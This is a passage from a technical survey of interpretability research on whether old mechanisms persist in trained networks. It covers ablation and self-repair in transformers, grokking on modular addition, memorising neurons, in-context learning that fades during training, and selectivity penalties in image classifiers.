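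Self-repair is partly a side effect of rescaling. Before computing its prediction, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves everything else larger and raises the scores of words that other parts of the network were already promoting. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, though they warn against taking the number as precise. Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract the head's output and do so less when it is removed. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the rescaling factor fixed during ablation, or at least not setting outputs to zero, which changes the stream's size the most. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, fixing the factor made the backup heads easier to find, and the 94% rose to 98%, so rescaling can't account for those backups.

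Two of their observations bear on old features. Heads that attend to the previous word, which any bigram rule that looks beyond the current word would need, did not seem to undergo self-repair, though Rushing and Nanda call this evidence anecdotal. They also found that the backup heads in the name task copy names in other kinds of text. A part can therefore be dormant on the task a researcher chose but regularly active on other text.

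Ablation also puts a network into states that may never arise from any input and that it was not trained to handle. This weakens the evidence for dormant backups more than for the other fates, because all the evidence that distinguishes a backup from residue comes from a network the researcher has already damaged. In the invented example, the rise from 2.60 to 3.40 might mean that a backup has been removed, or that the damaged network has become so fragile that losing almost anything would have hurt it as much.

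#### Backup or counterweight?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that most backups switch on at all. Instead of deleting the main signal, they turned it down by degrees. They gave four language models pairs of true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each model that carried roughly half of the verdict. On their scale, a dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the neuron's signal intact, 0 sets it halfway between its values for the true and the false statement, and −1 swaps it for the opposite value. They then measured the contribution $E$ of each later part to the verdict and fitted

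$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda.$$

As the main signal weakens, the contribution of a backup that switches on when the signal fails should stay flat and then rise, while that of a part with a fixed connection to the signal should follow a straight line. Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. The slope was negative for 52 of them, meaning that they contributed more to the verdict as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these parts counterweights.

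A counterweight can look like a dormant backup. With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, for example, the part contributes nothing in the intact network, 0.25 at half dose and 0.5 at zero dose, even though it has not detected a failure or changed its behaviour. On this account, the usual ways of ablating apply unmeasured doses, because setting a neuron to zero or to its average gives a different $\lambda$ for every pair of statements.

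If this is right, it helps explain how backups survive training. A fully dormant backup receives no gradient to maintain it, but a counterweight acts on any ordinary input that makes the main signal weaker than usual, so training could maintain it through those inputs. However, the evidence comes from one true-or-false task and a smaller check on the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small. In that check, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the line, all as counterweights. Gong and colleagues describe the backups in this circuit as dormant, but they also found that the response grew as they removed more of the main heads, which fits a fixed connection about as well as a switch.

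### Overlapping effects in Geneformer

Researchers use "redundancy" for two patterns that have opposite signs in the double-ablation test. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer that learns from gene activity in single cells instead of text. He took groups of three dictionary features, most of them from the same biological pathway, and ablated every combination. For each feature in a late layer he then computed

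$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|},$$

where $d$ is the change that an ablation causes, relative to the normal spread of that feature's activity. For a single ablated feature the ratio is 1.0 by definition. It averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for three features from one pathway. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate ones in only 7 of 5,000 measurements.

Kendiukhov interprets these ratios as growing redundancy, since each further feature adds less. But they don't show that the features are backups for one another. When features are backups, removing them together does more damage than the sum of removing each one alone, by a factor of 1.9 for the name-copying heads. In the invented losses, the same ratio is 2.3 for the dormant backup and 0.54 for the reused part.

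If an early feature feeds a later one, we would expect ratios below 1, because breaking a chain at two points does little more damage than breaking it at one. Such chains are possible in the Geneformer study, where each group contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11. A perfect chain would give a ratio of 0.5 for two features and 0.33 for three, while complete independence would give 1. The measured ratios lie in between, but this could also be because the features carry some of the same information in parallel. Eight groups are too few to show how common either arrangement is. What happens to old features would differ between the two, so a study of persistence would also have to trace which features feed which.

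### Connections that never did any work

Some structure in a network looks like the remains of an old mechanism but never was one. An example is the stray weights between overlapping features, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call *interference weights* in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

Their simplest toy network has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer:

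$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b),$$

where $W$ compresses the features, $W^{\top}$ expands them again, $b$ is an adjustable offset and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The effective connections between features are the entries of $U = W^{\top}W$. Ideally every feature would connect to itself with weight 1 and to the others with weight 0. With 100 features and 20 dimensions this is impossible, because $U$ has rank at most 20 and the ideal table has rank 100.

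For example, a network that represents three features in a plane does best by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart, which gives every pair a connection of −0.5. When only one feature is active, the other two receive −0.5, but this does no harm because ReLU turns it into zero. When two are active at once, each reduces the other by half. The −0.5 connections serve no purpose and exist only because the network lacks a third dimension.

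Olah and colleagues use two definitions to separate real weights from interference. One compares the observed weights with the ideal weights of a network that doesn't have to share dimensions and treats the difference as interference. The other removes each connection in turn and counts it as real if the loss rises noticeably. They also trained a second network from a different random start. The real weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two.

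Many interference weights are small in the simplest model, but in a more complex one, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size. Deleting every small weight there would remove some real connections and keep some noise. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as very preliminary. Removing each connection in turn would take too much computation in a large model, because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features.

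Ablating one connection in a finished network doesn't distinguish a leftover from interference, because removing either leaves the loss no worse. The difference is that a leftover connection between "New" and "York" once lowered the loss, while an interference connection between "New" and, say, "walrus" never did. Since word-pair statistics come from the text, separate training runs should tend to learn the connection to "York", while interference should connect "New" to different words in each run. This is only a tendency, because Olah and colleagues found that interference becomes more structured with longer training, and one run may erase an old connection that another keeps.

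### Taking the weights apart

Most feature dictionaries describe activations, but a leftover mechanism consists of weights, and those may survive on inputs where they produce no activity. *Parameter decomposition* works on the weights directly. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, much of it the work of the research company Goodfire, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts,

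$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

where part $c$ reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes another, $U_c$. A part could, for example, read "New" and write "York".

A second network learns to estimate how necessary each part is at every word position. The method then weakens or removes the parts rated unnecessary, both at random and in the combinations that change the output most, and training penalises any resulting change. These combinations matter because two parts may cancel each other, so that removing either alone changes the output but removing both does not. A method that only removed all the parts rated unnecessary at once would miss such a pair, which could be an old rule and the mechanism that suppresses it.

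The decomposition used about 9,970 of its 38,912 available parts, and on average about 205 were necessary at any one position. Bushnaq and colleagues separately measure how strongly a part responds to its input. A part can respond strongly and still be unnecessary, for instance because later parts suppress its effect. Measuring both gives researchers a way to look for old weights that are still active but no longer useful.

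The method is not suited to finding dormant backups because it never removes a part scored as fully necessary. The main mechanism is therefore always present during the test, and its backup can look unnecessary everywhere. The decomposition also left out the matrices that turn words into numbers and numbers back into word scores, where the direct form of the bigram rule would be.

Parameter decomposition may also miss small contributions. Running the model with only the parts rated necessary raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. That increase of 0.23 is larger than the 0.10 that the side mechanism contributes in the invented example. With enough search, an adversary could still wreck the output by removing only parts rated unnecessary. In its current form, the method can help researchers choose which weights to test for leftovers, but it can't be used to prove that the remaining weights do nothing.

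### What a good study would control for

Any ablation does some damage, so the effect of removing an old feature needs a baseline. The usual baseline is removing random features of the same number and size from the same layers, both with the newer mechanism present and without it. If random removals also raise the loss from 2.60 to about 3.40, the old feature is not a backup. Gong and colleagues also ran a control for the mechanism they removed first. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets did not expose the documented backups, which ranked slightly below chance, so the compensation was specific to the main heads and not a reaction to damage in general.

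The choice of test inputs matters as much as the ablation. The bigram rule and its successor make the same prediction on most text, so an average over all positions can hide the exceptions. If removing the old rule changes the loss by 1.0 at one position in 2,000, the average changes by only 0.0005. Gains and losses can also cancel. In an article about New Haven, the newer mechanism should predict "Haven" after "New", while the old rule still gives "York" a higher score. If the old rule remains as a side mechanism, removing it would improve the prediction there and worsen it in articles about New York. A good study therefore includes inputs on which the two rules predict different words, and measures the scores of those words as well as the average loss.

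Results from a single training run may reflect its random starting weights. Several runs with different starting weights would show whether the old feature persists regularly, and help distinguish it from interference. The comparison should match features by what activates them and what they affect, since the same feature will generally lie along a different direction in each run.

None of these controls shows that the feature is old. GPT-2's backup heads pass demanding tests of whether they compensate, but experiments on the finished model don't show whether those heads formed before the main ones or once performed the same function. Finding out requires a series of checkpoints from training. Ablating a superseded feature should do considerable damage at an early checkpoint, before the newer mechanism exists, and less as that mechanism forms. The researcher also has to confirm that the ablations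 target the same feature at every checkpoint, because its direction may shift as the weights change.

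## Small networks trained until one solution replaces another

Researchers rarely fully understand either the old mechanism or the new one in a large language model, but they understand both in a few small networks, where they can also save as many checkpoints as they like. Some of these networks memorise their training examples and much later learn a general method. Others first work out answers from examples in their input and later rely on information stored in their weights.

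### Grokking on modular addition

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported grokking, in which their small networks sometimes went from chance-level to perfect accuracy on unseen examples long after overfitting the training examples. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network computes. This is the study of arithmetic networks that Nanda discussed on AXRP.

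The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. A one-layer transformer trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs (30%) for 40,000 steps, processing its whole training set at each step. The weight decay was 1, ten times the typical value for language models. The network had memorised its training pairs by about step 1,400. It did badly on the other pairs until around step 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

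The finished network turns addition into rotation. It represents a number $n$ by the angle $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. The input weights supply the sines and cosines of these angles for both numbers, $a$ and $b$. The attention and feed-forward layers combine them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y,$$

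where $x$ and $y$ are the angles of the two numbers.

The output weights then give each possible answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right remainder. A single frequency does not separate the answers well. At $k=14$, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Networks with other random starting weights learned the same method with different frequencies.

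Because the general method uses only five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could separate it from the memorised answers. They broke the output scores down into waves of every frequency and calculated two losses. The *restricted loss* is calculated from only the waves that the general method uses, so it measures how well that method would do alone. The *excluded loss* is calculated on the training pairs after removing those waves. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing five would hardly affect them, and the excluded loss therefore measures how well memorisation would do without the general method. In the double-ablation test, the restricted loss corresponds to removing the old mechanism and the excluded loss to removing the new one.

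Calculated throughout training, these losses divide it into three phases.

| Phase | Steps | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The loss on the training pairs falls in the first phase and then stays low, so it doesn't reveal the change. During circuit formation, the network gradually stops relying on memorised answers, even for the pairs it has memorised. Accuracy on unseen pairs improves well after the general method is in place, because what is left of the memorised solution still disturbs the output. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes this disturbance as noise that heavily hampers the general algorithm until the cleanup. For part of training,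 keeping only the five frequencies made the network more accurate.

The superseded mechanism therefore hurt performance, but only on pairs outside the training set, which produce no gradient. Nanda and colleagues attribute its removal to weight decay. This is plausible because, with their learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, a weight that receives no gradient halves about every 690 steps and loses 99% of its size over the 4,600 steps of the cleanup.

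Hardly any of the memorised solution seems to survive as a backup, since ablating the five frequencies in the finished network reduced its performance to chance. Some structure outside the general method did remain, because removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the final loss by 70%, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000007. Nanda and colleagues don't identify this remainder as old memorisation, and it could equally be imprecision in the new method. The input weights also contained a sixth strong frequency that later parts of the network barely used. It may be left over from an earlier solution, but showing this would require an earlier checkpoint at which the network did use it.

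When Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay, the network never generalised. Its excluded loss didn't rise either, which suggests the general method never formed. The experiment therefore can't show what happens to memorised answers when a better mechanism exists and nothing shrinks the weights. Dropout led to grokking in some runs without weight decay, so the switch doesn't require weight decay.

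Barez and colleagues still present this sequence as the accepted account in 2026 and explain the competition by circuit efficiency. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) agrees that weight decay is mainly responsible for the delayed generalisation but calls the precise dynamics unclear. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar delay in a linear network that could not memorise its data at all. The network stayed for a long time at the best fit with one component, then moved abruptly to the best fit with two, which is closer to extending an old solution than to replacing it. A late jump in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network has discarded anything.

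### Memorising neurons when some labels are wrong

Once Nanda's network had learned its general method, it no longer needed the memorised answers, because the method gives the right answer for every pair. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) replaced some of the training answers with random ones. The general method's answers count as wrong on those examples, so a network can learn the random ones only by memorising them.

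They used addition modulo 97 and a network with a single layer of 500 neurons between input and output. In the main experiments the network trained on half of all pairs, about 4,700, and 35% of these had random labels. The general solution is again built from waves, so a neuron that takes part in it has weights that rise and fall regularly from one number to the next. Doshi and colleagues measured this regularity with the *inverse participation ratio*. If $\tilde u_i$ are the strengths of the different frequencies in a neuron's weights, the ratio is

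$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_i |\tilde u_i|^4}{\left(\sum_i |\tilde u_i|^2\right)^2}.$$

This measure is 1 if all the strength is at one frequency, and 1/97 if it is spread evenly over all 97. Each neuron's score is the average over its three sets of weights, two for the input numbers and one for the answer.

Without weight decay, the network got nearly all unseen pairs right and also reproduced nearly all the random labels. Its neurons formed two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ones. Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time to find out what each group did. When they started with the lowest ratios, the network stopped reproducing the random labels but still did well on unseen pairs and on correctly labelled training pairs. When they started with the highest, accuracy on unseen pairs fell, but the network still reproduced the random labels. Memorisation and the general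 method therefore coexisted in largely separate neurons.

Adding weight decay changed the balance, with everything else held constant.

| Weight decay | Unseen pairs | Training pairs with random labels | Memorising neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all right | Nearly all memorised | A distinct group |
| 5 | Nearly all right | Some memorised, true answer for others | Fewer |
| 15 | Nearly all right | True answer for nearly all | Almost none |
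| 20 | Right at first, then guesses | Guesses by the end | All weights shrink towards zero |

At a weight decay of 15, the network scores about 65% on its training set because it gives the true answer for examples with random labels. With enough regularisation (any method, such as weight decay, that limits how closely a network fits its training data), the network first reaches high accuracy on both seen and unseen pairs. Later, its training accuracy drops suddenly as it stops fitting the random labels.

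Memorising neurons survived without weight decay, but this is weak evidence that the network needs them, since there was no decay to remove them. The runs with a weight decay of 5 make a fairer comparison. With no random labels, the memorising solution became redundant as the network grokked, and the neurons shifted towards high ratios. With 35% random labels and the same decay, network and amount of data, some examples still had to be memorised, and a group of memorising neurons remained.

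That rule holds only at moderate weight decay. When Doshi and colleagues raised the decay to 15, memorisation disappeared even though a third of the training examples still required it. By the survival condition derived earlier, the penalty on the old mechanism's weights had exceeded even a large benefit.

#### What the surviving neurons still do

On the randomly labelled pairs, the output scores had two peaks, one at the true answer and one at the random label, and the network gave the answer with the higher peak. At a decay of 5, the two peaks were about equally high. Removing the high-ratio neurons from this network made it reproduce more of the random labels. The network had already memorised these labels, but the general method had produced higher scores for the true answers. The memorised answers are a retained side mechanism rather than a dormant backup, because they contributed to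 the output scores even in the intact network. Accuracy alone would not reveal that contribution.

With a limited number of neurons, the general method leaves small errors in the output scores. At low or zero decay, the low-ratio neurons also help cancel these errors, which hardly affects accuracy but does affect the loss. Removing every "memorising" neuron therefore removes part of the newer solution too, and the loss on unseen pairs first fluctuates instead of steadily improving. Under strong decay, the high-ratio neurons cancel the errors themselves.

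Whether the old neurons remain also depends on the kind of regularisation. Weight decay and dropout convert memorising neurons into generising ones, much as Olah suggested that other circuits would take over a weaker circuit's neurons. BatchNorm, which rescales each neuron's output by a learned factor, keeps the memorising neurons but gives them small factors. A network trained with BatchNorm can therefore give the same answers as one trained with weight decay while still containing the old neurons. In deeper networks and transformers, BatchNorm and dropout did not suppress the random labels in this way, and only weight decay did so reliably.

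Doshi and colleagues sorted neurons by how regular their weights were in trained networks, and did not track when each neuron took on its role. These neurons were also only partly superseded, because the general method replaced them on the correctly labelled pairs but nothing replaced them on the randomly labelled ones.

### In-context learning that fades

The cruder solution comes first in grokking but second in experiments on *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input without any change to the weights. A network with this ability uses whatever labels the input provides, even for things it has never seen. The cruder solution, *in-weights learning*, stores the right label for each thing during training, so it works only for things the training covered.

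In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer on a task it could solve in two ways. Each input contained eight pictures of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth picture to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from a match. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels instead. To see which strategy it used, they tested it on inputs that relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random, where memorized labels are useless and guessing is right half the time. Another test left out any matching picture, so that only memorized labels could help.

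In-context learning appeared first and then slowly faded, while accuracy with stored labels gradually rose and the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings did not show this decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning had peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps. Making the network deeper did not prevent the decline, but using more characters slowed it, as did a moderately uneven mix of common and rare characters.

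In-context learning faded even without regularisation, so weight decay can't be the cause. When Singh and colleagues added a penalty on the squared weights, in-context learning stopped fading, at least for as long as they trained, and the small amount of in-weights learning faded instead. Too strong a penalty made in-context learning fade again. The same kind of penalty removes the older solution in grokking but preserves it here. In both cases it weakens the solution that stores answers in the weights, which suggests that the size of the weights a solution needs matters more than which solution came first.

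Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning fades without the penalty because it competes with stored labels for space in the residual stream. Wider networks, which have more of that space, kept in-context learning for longer. To check whether width simply improves in-context learning, they also trained networks on data that only one of the two strategies could solve. Extra width consistently helped with stored labels but not with in-context learning, so the slower decline in wide networks probably came from weaker competition. This evidence is indirect because they had not yet identified the circuits behind either strategy.

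### Two strategies with shared parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, made the experiment small enough to trace the network's circuits. They used a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and a set of 12,800 characters. Each input contained two labelled pictures of characters, followed by a third picture to label. One of the labelled pictures always showed the same character as the third.

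The strategy that replaced in-context learning uses stored knowledge to choose among the labels in the input. Suppose a character had the label 24 throughout training. The finished network gives the right answer if 24 appears anywhere in the input, even next to the wrong picture. If 24 is missing, the network is right only 0.08% of the time, barely better than guessing among 12,800 labels. Singh and colleagues call this strategy *context-constrained in-weights learning*, shortened here to "constrained recall".

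Swapping the two labels in the input measured the balance between the strategies, because in-context learning follows the swapped labels while constrained recall sticks to those from training. In-context learning was dominant at first, the two coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training inputs, and constrained recall was dominant by the end.

#### What changed and what stayed

In-context learning needs both layers. Heads in the first layer copy information about each picture onto the label that follows it. Heads in the second layer, known as induction heads, use that information to find the label whose picture matches the last picture, and copy that label to the output. Constrained recall uses nearly the same second layer, but the first-layer heads that used to attend from a label to the preceding picture now attend to the label itself.

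Singh and colleagues showed this by exchanging weights between checkpoints of the same run. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost exactly as before, including during the period when in-context learning dominated. When they instead held the first layer at its weights from one checkpoint, behaviour barely changed after that point, regardless of changes in the second layer. The later solution therefore reuses the second-layer heads. The first-layer heads also survive but take on a different role, so the earlier computation disappears although its components remain.

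Constrained recall doesn't require this arrangement, since a one-layer network learned it just as well. But the finished two-layer network depended heavily on its first layer. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5% when that layer could no longer influence which label the second layer selects, and to 59.3% when it could no longer influence what the second layer copies. Guessing would give 50%. Studying only the finished network would reveal this dependence but not the earlier strategy, which used the same second layer.

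#### Cooperation and competition

In-context learning emerges more easily when it is not the only strategy available. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a fresh network got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer from a network that had ended in constrained recall. This complicates the idea that the second layer formed for in-context learning and was later reused for constrained recall.

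That second layer might still have carried traces of an earlier in-context phase. To rule this out, they repeated the experiment with second layers from a network trained only on data that required constrained recall. These also helped, but only if taken between roughly 10 million and 32 million inputs into that training. Layers from before then weren't ready, and later ones had probably become too specialised. The slower strategy therefore helped the faster one form before displacing it, so neither strategy simply developed from the other.

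Training the recall-only network further on the standard data, where both strategies work, gave evidence that the two strategies compete. In-context learning appeared briefly and then faded when this training started from an early checkpoint, and it never appeared when training started from a late one.

A small mathematical model reproduces this course of events. Four vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ have to approach target values, marked with stars, and gradient descent lowers the loss

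$$\left(\|a^*b^*c^* - abc\|^2 + \mu\right)\,\|d^*b^*c^* - dbc\|^2 + \alpha\,\|ad\|^2,$$

where the products are tensor products, which contain every combination of the vectors' entries. In-context learning needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, while constrained recall needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, as the first-layer heads can't fully serve both strategies. In the simulation $d$ had 160 entries and $a$ only 20, so $a$ learned faster. It came close to its target and then returned to zero as $d$ caught up. The constant $\mu$ is responsible for that reversal. It leaves in-context learning slightly imperfect, so improving $d$ still lowers the loss. With $\mu$ at zero, the faster strategy wins and stays.

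This led to the prediction that in-context learning would be good enough to persist if the matching picture were the identical drawing. In the standard data, it is a different drawing of the same character, so the match is imperfect. With identical drawings, in-context learning did persist in the small network. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network, though in that network it hadn't completely faded on the standard data by the end of the run.

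The older strategy was replaced here because it did slightly worse on the training data, even though it is more flexible on new inputs. So in the definition of a superseded feature, "better" has to mean better at lowering the training loss. Likewise, a language model's bigram rule wouldn't be replaced just because it is crude. It would have to do worse than an alternative on the training text.

### How far this carries over to large models

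Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same 3,800 pairs 40,000 times. When they trained networks on five-digit addition with fresh examples at every step, grokking did not occur, because a network that almost never gets the same example twice has little to memorise. Grokking returned when they used only 700 examples. Large language models train on much of their text only a few times, so their early solutions are less likely to be memorised answers than rough rules that also work on new text. The cleanup in grokking removes a memorised solution, which is right on new pairs only by luck. Grokking experiments have no equivalent of the bigram rule, which predicts the next token from the current one and is often right on new text.

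Weight decay also shrank unused weights far more in these runs than it would in a typical language model. The decay timescale is 1,000 steps in Nanda's main experiment and 20 steps in Doshi's at a decay of 5, so their runs lasted 40 and 100 timescales, compared with three in the earlier language-model example. In Nanda's network, a weight that went unused from the start would shrink to almost nothing.

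Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained 384 small networks on modular arithmetic and found a sharp boundary near a weight decay of 1.0 between those that grokked and those that did not. The boundary may differ for other networks or learning rates, but it means that the clearest evidence of old solutions disappearing comes from weight decay about ten times as strong as is usual for language models.

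When training stops also matters. Nanda's network was already close to perfect on unseen pairs at around step 10,000, but much of the cleanup was still to come. *ExPLAIND* (2025) studied a similar network whose training ended at step 1,939, as soon as accuracy on unseen pairs reached 100%, and a network stopped at that point may well contain more of its old solution. Training for much longer doesn't guarantee a stable result either. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) trained networks well past grokking, and their accuracy on unseen examples fell again. In one of them, new memorisation of particular training examples caused the drop. In-context learning can also return after fading, as it did when Singh and colleagues added feed-forward layers to the small transformer and used fewer drawings per character.

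An old strategy also fades only if the data allow another to replace it. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes a task in which each input assigns labels in its own way, with about 410 million different assignments over a training run. The network is too small to memorise them all, so memorisation cannot replace in-context learning. Ordinary text probably contains both facts that recur often enough to memorise and names or definitions that apply only within one document.

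In the 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues, a network ended up with both strategies only if training stopped at the right moment. They did not test large language models, but they suggest that language may delay the decline because it has many words, most of them rare. Large language models clearly use both strategies, so either the text keeps both useful or training ends before one displaces the other.

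## Experiments that block an early structure from forming

To test whether a network could have learned equally well without a feature, researchers can stop the feature from forming. They add a term to the training loss that grows with the feature's strength, train some networks with this penalty and some without, and compare the results. Ablating the feature at the end of training can't answer the same question, because the rest of the network developed with the feature in place. By applying the penalty during only part of training, researchers can also find out when the feature matters.

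Blocking a feature during training and ablating it at the end can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the network needs it. If the feature is needed only for later ones to form, blocking it would spoil training, even if ablating it at the end does no harm. Ablation can also do harm where blocking would not, when a network could have managed without a feature but has come to depend on it.

### Neurons that respond to one class

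An image classifier sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" or "bus". Some of its neurons respond mainly to a single class, even in layers far from the output. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this with a *selectivity index*,

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity on its favourite class, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. One that is active only for cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

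They then trained networks on the loss

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \alpha\,\overline{SI},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\overline{SI}$ is the average index over all layers except the output layer, which has to be selective. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They used two ResNets (a common family of image classifiers, numbered by how many layers they have) and a network similar to the older VGG16. The datasets were Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR10, two collections of small pictures.

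| Network and dataset | Reduction in selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | About 20-fold | About −2 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR10 | 10-fold | About −1 point |

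ResNet18 did best at $\alpha = -1$, where its accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60% and its average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. With penalties beyond −3.5, it did worse than the ordinary network. Saphra's remark to Quanta Magazine that classifiers improve without selective neurons therefore fits only one of the three networks, and that one kept well over half its selectivity. Rewarding selectivity hurt all three networks, and ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$.

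A network might satisfy the penalty by spreading the same class information over several neurons, so that no single neuron looks selective. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combination of neurons with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had done more than spread selectivity across neurons, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Any experiment of this kind needs such a check, because the penalty acts on a measurement of the structure and the network may keep the structure in a form that the measurement misses.

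### When selective neurons matter

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), including Leavitt and Morcos, followed up in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, for 90 epochs (full passes through the training images). Selectivity rose sharply in all layers within about the first fifth of the first epoch. In the early and middle layers it fell over the next few epochs and then levelled off, but it stayed high in the last group of layers, next to the output.

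At different points in training, the researchers switched off neurons one after another, starting with the most selective, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. In the early layers and one of the two middle groups, accuracy fell faster in the first epochs than later. The other middle group showed this pattern less clearly. When neurons were switched off in random order, accuracy fell at about the same rate throughout training. In these layers, random order also always reduced accuracy more than starting with the most selective neurons, so even when the selective neurons mattered most, they were not the most important ones there.

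Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons begin as a crude shortcut. In the first epochs, activity in the early layers closely resembles activity in the last layers, as it would if the network were passing rough class signals almost directly to the output. The resemblance later disappears. Both observations are consistent with the shortcut explanation, but they don't test it.

The suppression experiments penalized selectivity with $\alpha = -20$ in the early and middle layers only. When the penalty was applied from the start, accuracy stayed well below that of ordinary networks, even after 60 epochs. When it began at epoch 5, the networks did almost as well as ordinary ones. Starting it anywhere from epoch 1 to epoch 5 gave similar results, so the first epoch seems to matter most. But when the penalty was applied from the start and lifted after four epochs, the network caught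 up by about epoch 20, so missing the early burst of selectivity delayed learning without doing permanent harm.

They describe the selectivity that remains in the early and middle layers as vestigial. The ablations support the idea that these neurons become less important. However, removing them from a finished network did less damage than removing random ones, which doesn't mean it did none, so they may be a minor mechanism that the network has kept, rather than residue. The selectivity curves also average over whole groups of layers, so they can't show whether the neurons that are selective at the end are the same ones that were selective in the first epoch.

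### Reconciling the two results

One study found that networks can do without much of their selectivity, while the other found that suppressing it ruins training. The results differ mostly because the penalties differed in strength. Ranadive and colleagues found that at $\alpha = -1$, the best setting for ResNet18, the penalty had little effect on ResNet-50 whether it began at epoch 0 or epoch 5. The timing started to matter at −5 and mattered much more at −10 and −20.

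At the start of training, a selectivity penalty of strength 20 matters roughly as much as the classification task itself, while one of strength 1 matters far less. A classifier that guesses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a loss of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. If its average selectivity is 0.35, the stronger penalty adds 7 to that loss and the weaker one adds 0.35. The weaker penalty removes surplus selectivity, but the stronger one leaves hardly any. Both results are consistent with networks that form more selectivity than they need but learn poorly if almost none can form at the start.

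The strong penalty might also do harm because pushing hard on any property of a network that has barely begun to learn could disrupt it. Runs that introduced the penalty later don't rule this out, because by then the network had useful weights and less selectivity to remove. In the first few epochs, networks predicted some classes too often whether the extra term penalised selectivity or rewarded it, which looks more like general disruption than the loss of a particular shortcut. A better control would be an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property, applied from the first step.

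### Attention heads that follow grammar

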